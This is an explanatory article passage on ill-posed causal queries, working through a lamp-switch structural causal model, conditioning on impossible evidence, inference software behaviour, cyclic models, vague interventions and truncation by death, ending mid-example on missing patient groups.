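# Ill-posed causal questions: whether language models recognise them instead of answering

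## How a causal question gets its answer

Causal questions are about what produces what, such as whether aspirin stops a headache or whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists answer them with causal models, mathematical descriptions of how the quantities in a situation depend on one another. Researchers have recently also put such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test how well they reason about cause and effect.

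Some causal questions have no definite answer, even when they sound ordinary and include plenty of numbers. Either there is nothing to calculate, or several answers are equally possible. The right reply is then to point out what is wrong with the question. Finding the fault requires knowing a little about how an ordinary causal question gets its answer, which a small model of a lamp is enough to show.

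### The causal model

The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl built on the equation systems of mid-twentieth-century econometrics. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model itself accounts for
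- one equation for each of those variables, giving its value from its causes and from background factors
- a probability distribution over the background variables

The lamp model has a switch S, a backup battery B and a lamp L. Each takes the value 1 (on, or charged) or 0 (off, or flat). There are two background factors, U₁ for whatever puts the switch in its position and U₂ for whatever leaves the battery charged or flat. U₁ equals 1 with probability 0.5 and U₂ equals 1 with probability 0.2, independently of each other. The equations are:

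- S = U₁
- B = U₂
- L = 1 if S = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise L = 0

The equations run in one direction, from causes to effects. Flipping the switch can change the lamp, but smashing the lamp doesn't affect the switch. Only the background factors, U₁ and U₂, are random, and their values determine every other value in the model. The model therefore has four possible background states, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities of its two values. For example, the probability that the switch is on and the battery is charged is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability that the switch is on and the battery is flat is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

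### Three kinds of query

A causal query is a question about what is, would be or would have been true under a causal model. The answer is usually a probability or the size of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues sort queries into three layers, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining.

An association query concerns what one observation indicates about another. An example is how often the lamp is on when we observe that the switch is off. The formula is P(L=1 | S=0), where the bar means "given that".

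An intervention query concerns what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Its formula is P(L=1 | do(S=0)). Here do(S=0) means replacing the equation S = U₁ with S = 0 and leaving the other equations and the background probabilities unchanged.

A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened under an intervention, given what actually happened. An example is P(Lₛ₌₀=1 | S=1, L=1), the probability that the lamp would have been on if the switch had been set to off, given that both were in fact on. The subscript marks the intervention, and the terms to the right of the bar are the evidence.

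These are different questions even when everyday English doesn't distinguish them. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of two dice, with X for their sum and Y for their difference. If someone learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. But someone who misreports the sum as 2 has intervened on X without changing the dice, so the chance of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

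Their medical example covers all three layers. In an invented population, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. This association makes the drug look helpful, but if everyone had to take it, only 25 per cent would survive, against 40 per cent if nobody did. Of the patients who died without taking the drug, about 2 per cent would have survived had they taken it, because hardly any of them were resistant. A reply can therefore get the arithmetic right and still answer the wrong query.

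### The counterfactual calculation

In the lamp model, the switch and the lamp are both on. What is the probability that the lamp would have been on if the switch had been off?

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure with three steps, which go by the names abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means updating the probabilities of the background factors in light of the evidence, which here is S=1 and L=1. Two of the four background states have the switch off, so they are ruled out. The lamp is on in the other two, which have probabilities 0.1 (battery charged) and 0.4 (battery flat). These sum to 0.5, the probability of the evidence. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the updated probabilities, 0.2 for a charged battery and 0.8 for a flat one.

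Action means carrying out the intervention on the equations by replacing S = U₁ with S = 0. The lamp's equation does not change, but with the switch fixed at 0 it reduces to L = B.

The prediction step runs the altered model on the updated background states. The lamp is on if the battery is charged and off if it is flat, so the probability that it is on is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2.

| Switch factor U₁ | Battery factor U₂ | Probability at the start | Lamp in fact | Probability after the evidence | Lamp with the switch set to off |
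|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | on | 0.2 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | on | 0.8 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | on | 0 | on |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | off | 0 | off |

The whole procedure fits in one formula. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), a paper on AI agents, has it as an integral: go through every background state, count 1 if the altered model gives the outcome in question and 0 if it does not, and weight each count by the state's updated probability. With only four states the integral is the short sum above. The same number also comes out as a ratio:

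P(Lₛ₌₀=1, S=1, L=1) / P(S=1, L=1) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

Bareinboim and colleagues calculate their 2 per cent for the untreated patients in this way, dividing 0.0105 by 0.483. The denominator is the probability of the evidence, and the calculation works only if that probability is greater than zero.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) emphasizes that, within a structural causal model, the three steps define the counterfactual rather than estimate a fact that exists independently of them. The result also depends heavily on the details of the model, including how the background factors enter. So if the steps yield no result, there is no further fact about the lamp for a better method to find.

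The other kinds of query are simpler cases of the same calculation. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that leaving the action step empty gives an association query, and leaving the abduction step empty gives an intervention query. For the lamp, both also come to 0.2, but this is a peculiarity of the example. Nothing influences both the switch and the battery, so the lamp is as likely to be lit when the switch is found off as when it is set to off. And because a lamp with its switch on is lit whatever the state of the battery, the evidence S=1 and L=1 doesn't change the probability that the battery is charged.

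With slightly different evidence, abduction affects the answer. Suppose the lamp is on and nobody has looked at the switch. The lit lamp is some evidence that the battery is charged. Three background states are consistent with a lit lamp, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The battery is charged in the two states with probability 0.1, so the chance that the lamp would have been on with the switch off is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

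The textbook section *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning* has a model in which the evidence matters for another reason. A captain may order two shooters to fire at a prisoner. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner, just as either cause was enough in the lamp example. But the captain's order links the shooters, so learning that the second one fired makes it more likely that the first one did too. The prisoner would therefore probably be dead even if the second had not fired.

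Someone who ignores the evidence in the lamp question still arrives at 0.2, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a language model can do counterfactual reasoning. Such shortcuts are common. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, generated intervention and counterfactual questions automatically and found that 57.9 per cent of them could be answered by a calculation from a lower layer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 29.3 per cent of the shortcut questions right and 17.1 per cent of the others. The lamp question is still a good example because a reader can check every step by hand.

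### Observing one thing and supposing another

The lamp question contains both S=1 and do(S=0), which are consistent because they concern different worlds. S=1 is a fact about the actual world, used to narrow down the background state. do(S=0) turns the switch off in a hypothetical world with the same background state and one altered equation.

Pearl notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the modern definition in 1966 but could not resolve the clash between an observed value and a different hypothetical one. They lacked the operation of wiping out an equation. Once the equation S = U₁ is removed, the switch no longer has to match U₁ in the hypothetical world, so the clash disappears.

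*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the interventional reading of a counterfactual as holding the background conditions fixed across the actual and counterfactual worlds and changing the causal laws to account for any difference. The paper studies the opposite reading, which keeps the laws and supposes that the background conditions were different. Here "counterfactual" always has the interventional sense.

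The notation must also keep the actual and hypothetical worlds separate. In the lecture slides *Causal Inference*, Rushing (2021) gives the example of a driver who spent an hour on the road and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. If we write this as the expected driving time given do(freeway) and a driving time of one hour, the same variable appears on both sides of the bar and the expression can only equal one hour. The actual and hypothetical driving times therefore need separate symbols. The lamp formula uses subscripts to separate the worlds, and *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning* uses a prime mark. Without such a device, L=1 and S=1 in P(L=1 | do(S=0), S=1) would by convention both describe the altered world, where the switch cannot be on.

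The lamp's observed state, L=1, likewise helps to update the background factors, but after that the hypothetical lamp can be on or off. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence takes Kennedy's killing as given, while the second leaves open whether he was killed. Someone who took the lit lamp as given in the same way would reason that, with the switch off, the battery must be charged, and would answer 1 instead of 0.2.

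### Ill-posed queries

The lamp question is an answerable query, meaning that the information supplied determines exactly one correct answer. A query is ill-posed if the information does not do this. It may have no value, as when its evidence describes something that the model makes impossible, or it may have a value that the information leaves open. The term comes from mathematics, where a well-posed problem must have a solution, the solution must be unique, and it must change smoothly with the data. Only the first two conditions matter here.

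The wording of a causal question doesn't always show whether it is ill-posed. If we remove the battery's 0.2 from the description of the lamp, the question reads exactly as before, but its answer could be anything from 0 to 1. A question is not ill-posed merely because it is difficult or supposes something contrary to fact, as every ordinary counterfactual does.

Software for causal calculations may flag some of these cases by returning "NaN" ("not a number"). *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of synthetic test data that discards such queries by default. A language model replying in prose has no built-in equivalent.

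Ill-posed questions matter to evaluators because a numerical answer to one looks like any other number. Dai and colleagues found a question in CaLM, a benchmark of causal reasoning, whose official answer is −0.3546. According to their analysis, the question leaves out probabilities needed to determine an answer.

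## Why conditioning on an impossible event gives no answer

Suppose someone reports that the switch is on and the lamp is off, and asks whether the lamp would have been on if the switch had been off. This differs from the earlier lamp question only in the observed state of the lamp. But in the lamp model, the lamp is always lit when its switch is on, so the evidence S=1 and L=0 is impossible.

The three-step calculation fails at abduction because the evidence rules out all four background states, so no state remains in which to carry out the intervention.

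The conflict here is between two reported facts about the actual world. The supposition that the switch was off does not cause it, because that supposition concerns only the hypothetical world.

### Zero divided by zero

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Here E is the evidence and A is the event that the lamp would have been on with the switch off. A and E together cannot be more probable than E alone. So when P(E) is 0, the numerator is also 0, and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

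Perhaps the fault lies only in writing the definition as a division. The philosopher Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that theories of conditioning on events of probability zero all start by replacing the ratio with a product:

P(A | E) × P(E) = P(A and E)

This equation makes sense for any E, but for the impossible lamp evidence it becomes x × 0 = 0. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies this, so the equation cannot determine an answer. Five divided by zero fails for a different reason, since no number satisfies x × 0 = 5.

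The other rules of probability don't narrow the choice much. The probabilities of A and not-A, given the same evidence, must add up to 1. Anyone who picks 0.3 for a lit lamp must therefore pick 0.7 for a dark one, but 0.8 and 0.2 would also satisfy the rule.

Another familiar rule, that P(A | E) should be 1 if E guarantees A, leads to a contradiction when E is impossible. If E holds in no background state, then there is no state in which E holds and A fails, so E guarantees every A. The rule then gives probability 1 to the lamp having been on and probability 1 to it having been off, and these add up to 2 instead of 1.

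The lamp question with impossible evidence is an undefined query, which is an ill-posed query that has no value even when the whole causal model is known. More data about the lamp would therefore not help.

### The answer depends on the repair

Someone who saw a dark lamp with its switch on would conclude that the model was slightly wrong, because bulbs burn out and people misread things. We could therefore try to answer the question by adding one of these faults to the model with a tiny probability, calculating the answer, and letting that probability shrink to zero. If every sensible addition led to the same number, it would be reasonable to treat that number as the answer.

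We can first allow for burnt-out bulbs by adding a background factor that makes the bulb fail with probability ε, independently of the switch and the battery. The lamp now lights only if the bulb works. The evidence has probability 0.5 × ε, the probability that the switch is on and the bulb has failed. Every background state that fits the evidence has a failed bulb. Abduction carries that failed bulb over into the hypothetical world, where the lamp stays dark whatever the state of the battery. So P(A and E) is 0, and the answer is 0 / (0.5ε) = 0 for every ε above zero. The limit as ε approaches zero is therefore also 0.

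Suppose instead that bulbs never fail but the observer misreads the lamp with probability δ, independently of everything else. The evidence is that the switch is on and the observer reports a dark lamp. With the switch on, the lamp must be lit, so the report is a misreading, and the evidence has probability 0.5 × δ. The misreading doesn't change the probability that the battery is charged, which is 0.2. With the switch off, the lamp would be on exactly when the battery is charged, so P(A and E) = 0.5 × δ × 0.2 = 0.1δ. Again δ cancels, and the answer is 0.1δ / 0.5δ = 0.2, which is also the limit as δ approaches 0.

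Both altered models become indistinguishable from the original as ε and δ shrink. Their answers to this one question never come any closer together.

Other repairs give other answers. If both faults can occur and are equally likely, the answer is 0.1. If misreadings are k times as likely as failures, it tends to 0.2 × k/(1 + k), which can be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Higher values need a different fault, such as a fuse that blows, with tiny probability η, only when the switch is on and the battery is charged. If the lamp is then dark with its switch on, the battery must be charged. With the switch off, the fuse would have held and the battery would have lit the lamp, so the answer is 1. Mixtures of these faults can give any answer from 0 to 1.

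| Fault added to the model | P(E) | P(A and E) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bulb fails with probability ε | 0.5ε | 0 | 0 |
| The observer misreads the lamp with probability δ | 0.5δ | 0.1δ | 0.2 |
| A fuse blows with probability η when the switch is on and the battery is charged | 0.1η | 0.1η | 1 |

Choosing among the rows requires knowing how often bulbs fail compared with how often observers make mistakes, or how the wiring behaves under load, and the lamp model includes none of this information.

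### Events of probability zero that can happen

An event can have probability zero and still be possible. In a model that treats blood pressure as continuous, the probability that a patient's pressure is exactly 120 is zero, and so is the probability of almost every other exact value. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most ten values can have a probability above one tenth, at most a hundred can have one above one hundredth, and so on. All the other values in the continuum have probability zero. Each patient still has some exact pressure, so an event of probability zero occurs whenever a patient has one of these values.

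Statisticians condition on such events routinely, with the help of probability densities. A density gives the probability per unit of a quantity, here per unit of blood pressure. Suppose that half of a group of patients take a drug. Pressures in the treated half follow a bell curve centred on 120, those in the untreated half follow one centred on 130, and both have a standard deviation of 10. At exactly 120 the density is 0.0399 among the treated and 0.0242 among the untreated. The probability that a patient with a pressure of exactly 120 takes the drug is then

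0.0399 / (0.0399 + 0.0242) ≈ 0.62

The halves are equal in size, so their shares cancel. Ordinary conditioning on narrower and narrower ranges leads to the same figure. About 59 per cent of patients between 110 and 130 take the drug. The figure is 62 per cent between 119 and 121, and narrowing the range further barely changes it.

This works because ranges of pressure close to 120 already have positive probability in the model, and the answers for those ranges converge to a single number. The lamp's switch is either on or off, and no case in the model is close to a dark lamp with its switch on, so the limits in the previous section required adding new faults.

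Evidence can also be impossible in a continuous model. If a model calculates a patient's weight in pounds from the weight in kilograms, no patient in it can weigh 70 kilograms and 100 pounds, or anything close to both. Narrow enough ranges around that pair of values therefore also have probability zero, so conditioning on them would mean dividing by zero. Evidence is impossible if the model can produce neither it nor anything arbitrarily close to it. A probability of zero is enough to show this only when the variables are discrete.

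Easwaran similarly distinguishes conditions that someone has ruled out from conditions that merely have probability zero. He regards only the second kind as a serious problem for the ratio. In his view, we use conditional probabilities for purposes such as learning from evidence and comparing hypotheses, none of which requires conditioning on something already excluded.

### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

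Densities alone don't always settle the answer. The standard example is the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. Someone picks a point on a perfectly round globe, with equal areas equally likely, and reports that it lies on a particular meridian, a line running from pole to pole. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

Taking a limit gives an answer of one half, although one third seems obvious because the latitudes within 30 degrees of the equator take up 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees. This method replaces the meridian with a thin wedge between two neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Half of the wedge's area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, however thin the wedge becomes.

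If we instead surround the same meridian with a band of constant width, equal lengths of the meridian have equal areas around them, so the answer tends to one third as the band shrinks. Other shapes give other answers. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) considers strips around the equator that are wider in the west than in the east. As these strips shrink, the probability that a point within them is in the western hemisphere remains above one half.

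The wedge and the band correspond to different ways of learning where the point is. Someone who measures its longitude exactly learns which of all the meridians it lies on. Someone who measures its distance from one particular line, and gets zero, learns which of many parallel lines it lies on. Kolmogorov solved the problem by making the conditional probability depend on this family of possible results as well as on the result that occurred.

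Once the family is fixed, consistency determines the answer, because the conditional probabilities, averaged over all possible results of the measurement, must equal the unconditional probability. Half of the globe's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator. All meridians are alike, so each must have the same conditional probability of one half. If each had one third, the average would be one third instead of one half. In practice, a modeller can supply the missing information by naming the quantity measured, specifying how to take the limit, or writing the conditional distribution into the model.

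Easwaran quotes Joseph Kadane and colleagues, who object to this dependence because they think a statistician who learns that an event has occurred must be able to work from that alone. Easwaran replies that evidence always comes from some set of possible results, and that ignoring the set causes mistakes even in simple cases. In a well-known puzzle, two of three prisoners will die in the morning. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, hears "prisoner 1", and concludes that his own chance of survival has risen from one third to one half. But the guard could only have said "prisoner 1" or "prisoner 2". If the guard would have been equally likely to give either answer if prisoner 3 were to survive, prisoner 3's chance is still one third.

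Rescorla (2015) also defends Kolmogorov's approach. He compares the paradox to cases in which a person rationally holds different attitudes to one thing under two descriptions, such as "the morning star" and "the evening star". Easwaran doubts this diagnosis, because the two answers differ even when everyone knows that both descriptions pick out the same line.

The disagreement is about why the extra information matters, and for the sphere the extra information is enough. For the lamp it isn't. Let the family of possible results be the four combinations of switch and lamp:

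| Observed switch and lamp | Probability | Chance that the lamp would be on with the switch off |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| off, on | 0.1 | 1 |
| off, off | 0.4 | 0 |
| on, off | 0 | x |

The average must equal the unconditional probability that the battery is charged, which is 0.2. It does for any value of x, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 × x = 0.2. Kolmogorov's requirement never constrains the answers for results whose total probability is zero. It doesn't constrain the answer for a single meridian on the sphere either, but there one can require neighbouring meridians to have similar answers. This isn't possible for the lamp, because its impossible result has no neighbouring results.

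### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Some philosophers and mathematicians treat conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it by the ratio, which they see as a rule it obeys when P(E) is greater than zero. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each built a system of this kind in the 1950s, and Hájek has made the fullest case for the view.

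Hájek gives examples of conditional probabilities that seem obvious but cannot be calculated from the ratio. A point that lies on the equator has a one-half chance of being in the western hemisphere, even though the equator has no area. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads if Joe tosses it, even if nobody has any idea how likely Joe is to toss it. Hájek concludes that we should define ordinary probabilities in terms of conditional ones, so that the probability of A is its probability given something that must be true.

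Hájek also holds that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself, even one already known to be false. After a coin has landed heads, the probability that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, is still 1. Easwaran sees no clear meaning in such a probability. But even if Hájek is right, the principle only assigns probability 1 to what has already been conditioned on. It would make the lamp certain to be dark given that it is dark, but would not determine what the lamp would have done with the switch off.

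Easwaran reports a result by John Kemeny that, for simple languages with finitely many basic statements, turns Popper's axioms into an ordered list of probability distributions. The first distribution gives the ordinary probabilities. P(A | E) is the ratio P(A and E) / P(E), calculated in the first distribution on the list that gives E a positive probability. If none does, every statement has probability 1 given E, including the statement that E is false.

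For the lamp, the original model goes at the top, with bulbs that never fail and observers who never make mistakes. The evidence has probability zero there, so the calculation moves down to the next distribution, which covers cases where something has gone wrong. The answer is 0 if that distribution contains only failed bulbs and 0.2 if it contains only misreadings, and the axioms allow either. Easwaran makes the same point using only a statement A with probability one half and a statement B with probability zero, for which the probability of A given B can be anything.

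The system allows for an answer, but someone has to supply it by specifying a backup distribution. Without one, the lamp evidence makes every event certain, which is useless. Rényi's system avoids that result by not allowing conditioning on an event that contains no possibilities. His later version also excludes the interesting cases of probability zero, because it allows conditioning on one event within another only if the first has positive probability given the second.

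Infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number, can give the right ratio for the equator. If the equator has an infinitesimal probability and its western half has half of that, the ratio is one half. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal is meant. A further difficulty is that the lamp example would require one infinitesimal for failed bulbs and another for misreadings, and the answer would depend on how the two compare, just as it did with ε and δ.

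### How inference software handles impossible evidence

Programs that calculate conditional probabilities need a way to handle impossible evidence. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes an algorithm from 2007, called IDC*, that checks for it first. IDC* takes a counterfactual query and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and works out whether experiments could determine the answer. It starts by running a simpler algorithm, ID*, on the evidence alone. If the result is 0, the evidence is impossible and IDC* returns UNDEFINED. Otherwise it returns either a formula for the answer or FAIL, which means that experiments cannot determine one. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives a full account of which queries belong in each of these groups.

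Tikka (2022) implemented both algorithms in software, described in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, and distinguishes undefined queries from those whose answer is zero. Suppose a drug has no effect on a patient's age. The probability that a 40-year-old would have been 50 after taking the drug is 0. This query has an answer because its evidence, that the patient is 40, is possible, and only the event in question contradicts it. But if the evidence is that the patient is 40 and would have been 50 after taking the drug, the query is undefined because the evidence is impossible.

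IDC* can detect this contradiction from the graph alone, since no chain of arrows leads from the drug to age. It cannot detect the one in the lamp example, because the arrow from the switch to the lamp means only that the switch may affect the lamp. Only the equation specifies that an "on" switch always lights the lamp, and the algorithm never receives it. IDC* therefore treats the evidence as possible, continues, and ends in FAIL. The FAIL follows from a lemma in Shpitser and Pearl's paper, which shows that when one variable directly affects another, experiments cannot determine how the affected variable's actual value relates to its value under an intervention. IDC* thus groups an undefined query with queries that have an answer experiments cannot reveal.

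For simpler queries, the problem can surface later. If the query is how likely the battery is to be charged given the same evidence, IDC* would return a ratio with P(S=1, L=0) as the denominator, which turns out to be zero only when someone puts in the numbers.

Programs that have all the probabilities can detect when a query conditions on an impossible event. In *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking*, Salmani and Katoen (2020) use a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. They apply it to Bayesian networks, which are graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. When the evidence has probability zero, they class the query as "ill-conditioned".

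Srinivas and Breese (2013), in *IDEAL*, describe a software package for such networks, written around 1990, that offers several methods of calculation. They found that a program can divide by zero for two reasons. The user may have entered inconsistent evidence, which makes the query meaningless. Or the evidence may be consistent, but the method works through many combinations of other variables and reaches one that the evidence excludes.

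An excluded combination doesn't affect the final answer because its result has a weight of zero. Since x × 0 = 0 for every x, the program can skip the combination or assign its result any number.

Most of IDEAL's methods calculate the probability of the evidence along the way and, if it is zero, inform the user that the evidence is impossible. One family of methods lacks this check. It rearranges the network step by step and, whenever it would have to divide by zero, makes all the outcomes equally likely. This is safe as long as a later step multiplies the result by zero. But if the user's own evidence is impossible, the method returns the made-up distribution as its answer. For the lamp, it would report a probability of 0.5 that the battery is charged. Srinivas and Breese call this output "garbage", and the user could not tell from the number alone that the evidence was impossible.

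IDEAL's simulation method does not run on any network that contains impossible combinations. The package also has a function that slightly changes a network's probabilities so that none of them is zero. Every query then has an answer, but the answers depend on the changes. Suppose that, after the changes, a lamp with its switch on has the same tiny chance of being dark whether or not the battery is charged. Given that the switch is on and the lamp is dark, the probability that the battery is charged is 0.2. If the tiny chance is twice as large when the battery is charged, that probability is one third.

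## Other causal questions without a single answer

The lamp question was ill-posed because its evidence was impossible, but causal questions can also be ill-posed when their evidence is possible. Sometimes the model or the wording does not define a specific quantity to calculate. In other cases there is a true answer, but the available data are consistent with several answers.

### Equations with no solution, or several

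The lamp's equations run in one direction, so the background factors give every variable exactly one value. Equations that run in a circle, as in a feedback loop, may not do this. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1, with these equations:

- X = Y
- Y = 1 − X

If X is 1, then Y must be 0, but then X must be 0 as well. Starting from X = 0 leads to the same kind of contradiction. No pair of values satisfies both equations, so the probability that X is 1 is undefined. (If fractions were allowed, both variables could be one half.)

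If we change the second equation to Y = X, there are two solutions, because X and Y can both be 0 or both be 1. The model doesn't determine how often each occurs, so the probability that X is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that models without loops always have a unique solution, while models with loops may have none or several. But a loop is not a fault in itself. One of their examples, with the variables renamed, has three random disturbances e₁, e₂ and e₃:

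- A = B + e₁
- B = A + C + e₂
- C = −A + e₃

Substituting the third equation into the second cancels A and leaves B = e₂ + e₃. The values of A and C follow from that, so the solution is unique.

Now suppose an intervention sets C to 1. The second equation becomes B = A + 1 + e₂. Combining it with the first gives 0 = 1 + e₁ + e₂, which has probability zero because the disturbances follow bell curves. So we can't calculate how A would behave under do(C=1), even though we can calculate how it behaves without the intervention. If we also set B to 1, the equations have a solution again, A = 1 + e₁. Whether a query has an answer therefore depends on the equations that remain after the intervention.

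Conversely, an intervention query can have an answer even when the original model has no solution. For the contradictory pair X = Y and Y = 1 − X, setting X to 1 removes the equation X = Y and leaves Y = 0.

Specifying how the loop behaves over time can repair such a model. Suppose each variable responds to the other's value one second earlier. The contradictory pair then cycles through four states, and X is 1 half of the time. For the pair that copy each other, we would also need their starting values.

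### Vague interventions

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán used the question "Does water kill?" in 2016 to show how a causal question can be too vague to have an answer. Drinking fresh water is usually harmless, but drinking from London's Broad Street pump during the cholera outbreak of 1854 could be fatal. Hernán recommends adding details to a question until any remaining vagueness no longer matters.

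He and Sarah Taubman had earlier made the same criticism of research on obesity. The number of people who would die if everyone had a body mass index (BMI) of 20 may depend on how people reached that BMI, for example through exercise or liposuction. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a more general constraint, under which a variable is suitable for studying its effect on an outcome only if there are well-defined interventions on it.

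Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that an effect can be defined without naming a means of intervention. In his account, do(obesity=x) describes a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves diet, exercise and any other possible cause of the change as they were, while the processes that respond to obesity continue to do so. Pearl considers it irrelevant that no doctor can carry out such an intervention. We can ask how tyre pressure affects the smoothness of a ride, for example, even though the pressure changes only when the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it changes.

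An invented example shows how the two kinds of question differ. Suppose a man's risk of dying within ten years is 10 per cent, plus 10 percentage points if he is obese and minus 4 if he exercises. He is obese and does not exercise, so his risk is 20 per cent. The correct figure for his risk without obesity depends on which question is asked. If he took up exercise and lost the weight, it would be 6 per cent. If surgery removed the weight but added 3 points of risk, it would be 13 per cent. Pearl's do(not obese) changes only the obesity and gives 10 per cent.

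Hernán and Taubman describe the problem as a failure of consistency, the condition that someone who received a treatment has the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had assigned it. Pearl replies that consistency cannot fail in a structural model, because it follows from how the model defines a counterfactual. He thinks Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the methods of bringing it about, and argues that by their standard blood pressure would have no well-defined effects either.

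*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* raises the related objection that if states such as obesity and high blood pressure could not count as causes, epidemiologists could study only interventions, which would depart from methods that have worked well.

Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse measure and that a full description of obesity would include many factors. Two people with a BMI of 20 may have very different amounts of fat and muscle, so setting BMI to 20 could mean any of several changes to the body. Pearl himself holds that instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue" give a range of values without further assumptions.

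VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, defines a hypothetical intervention as the specification of a state, without requiring a practical procedure. The intervention is well defined if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, in that state. Pearl considers this compatible with the do-operator, but he disagrees with VanderWeele about cases such as the temperature of a town. VanderWeele thinks the wind and air pressure might also have to be different, while Pearl would hold them fixed.

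Pearl's reply is convincing when a question comes with a full structural model, because do(X=x) then refers to a particular change to the equation for a particular variable. Hernán's warning applies to questions in ordinary language, where the reader has to guess what changes and what stays the same.

### Outcomes that do not exist

Suppose a trial measures patients' quality of life two years after they start taking a drug, and some die before then. If a patient moves away, their quality of life is missing from the data, but it still has a value. A patient who has died has no quality of life to measure.

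Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses this problem, which he encountered while consulting on a trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The same difficulty affects studies of wages, which unemployed people do not have, and of final test scores when some students leave school early. Rubin illustrates it with an invented population of four groups:

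| Share of patients | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without the drug | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
| 40% | 600 | none (dead) | undefined |
| 20% | none (dead) | 800 | undefined |
| 20% | none (dead) | none (dead) | undefined |

Comparing the survivors in a randomised trial means comparing different kinds of people, because many survivors in the treated group would have died without the drug. The survivors' average quality of life is (0.2 × 900 + 0.4 × 600) / 0.6 = 700 with the drug and (0.2 × 700 + 0.2 × 800) / 0.4 = 750 without it, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life by 50 points.

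If death counts as a quality of life of zero, the average is 420 with the drug and 300 without it, a gain of 120 points. This assumes we know how to compare death with a poor quality of life. Rubin points out that a frail 90-year-old might prefer a score of 600 to death, while an Olympic athlete might not.

Rubin's solution is to consider only the people who would survive with or without the drug. Statisticians call the drug's average effect on these people the survivor average causal effect, and here it is +200. It has a value in the full model as long as such people exist. If there were none, we would again be conditioning on an impossible event.

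The new question may still be hard to answer from data. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, explain that researchers observe each patient's survival under only one of the two treatments, so they need strong assumptions to identify the patients who would survive under either treatment.

Researchers who cannot calculate an exact effect may still be able to find bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with what they know. Rubin reports bounds of −200 and +200 for his example. If we assume that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the range narrows to between −150 and 0. But the true effect, +200, is outside this range because the assumption is false in Rubin's population, where a fifth of the patients die only if they take the drug.

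Better information about the patients is safer than a convenient assumption. In an extended version of the example, the four groups start the trial with clearly different scores, averaging about 800, 500, 900 and 300, so researchers can tell the groups apart and recover the whole table.

*Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, a study of critical care trials, mentions two other ways to redefine the question: combining death and quality of life into a single outcome, or estimating what the effect would have been if all patients had survived. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining treatment effects in trials, warns that the second requires some mechanism by which the patients avoid death, and that researchers usually cannot specify one. Asking what would have happened "if nobody had died" therefore avoids the undefined outcome but leaves the intervention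 vague.

### Groups missing from the data

Suppose 30 per cent of the patients at a hospital have a severe form of a disease, and doctors never give these patients a certain drug. The other 70 per cent have a mild form, and some of them take the drug. Of those who take it, 80 per cent recover. What share of all patients would recover if everyone took it?

Assume that the mild patients who took the drug are representative of all mild patients. Let r be the unknown share of severe patients who would recover with the drug. The answer is then

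P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × r = 0.56 + 0.3r

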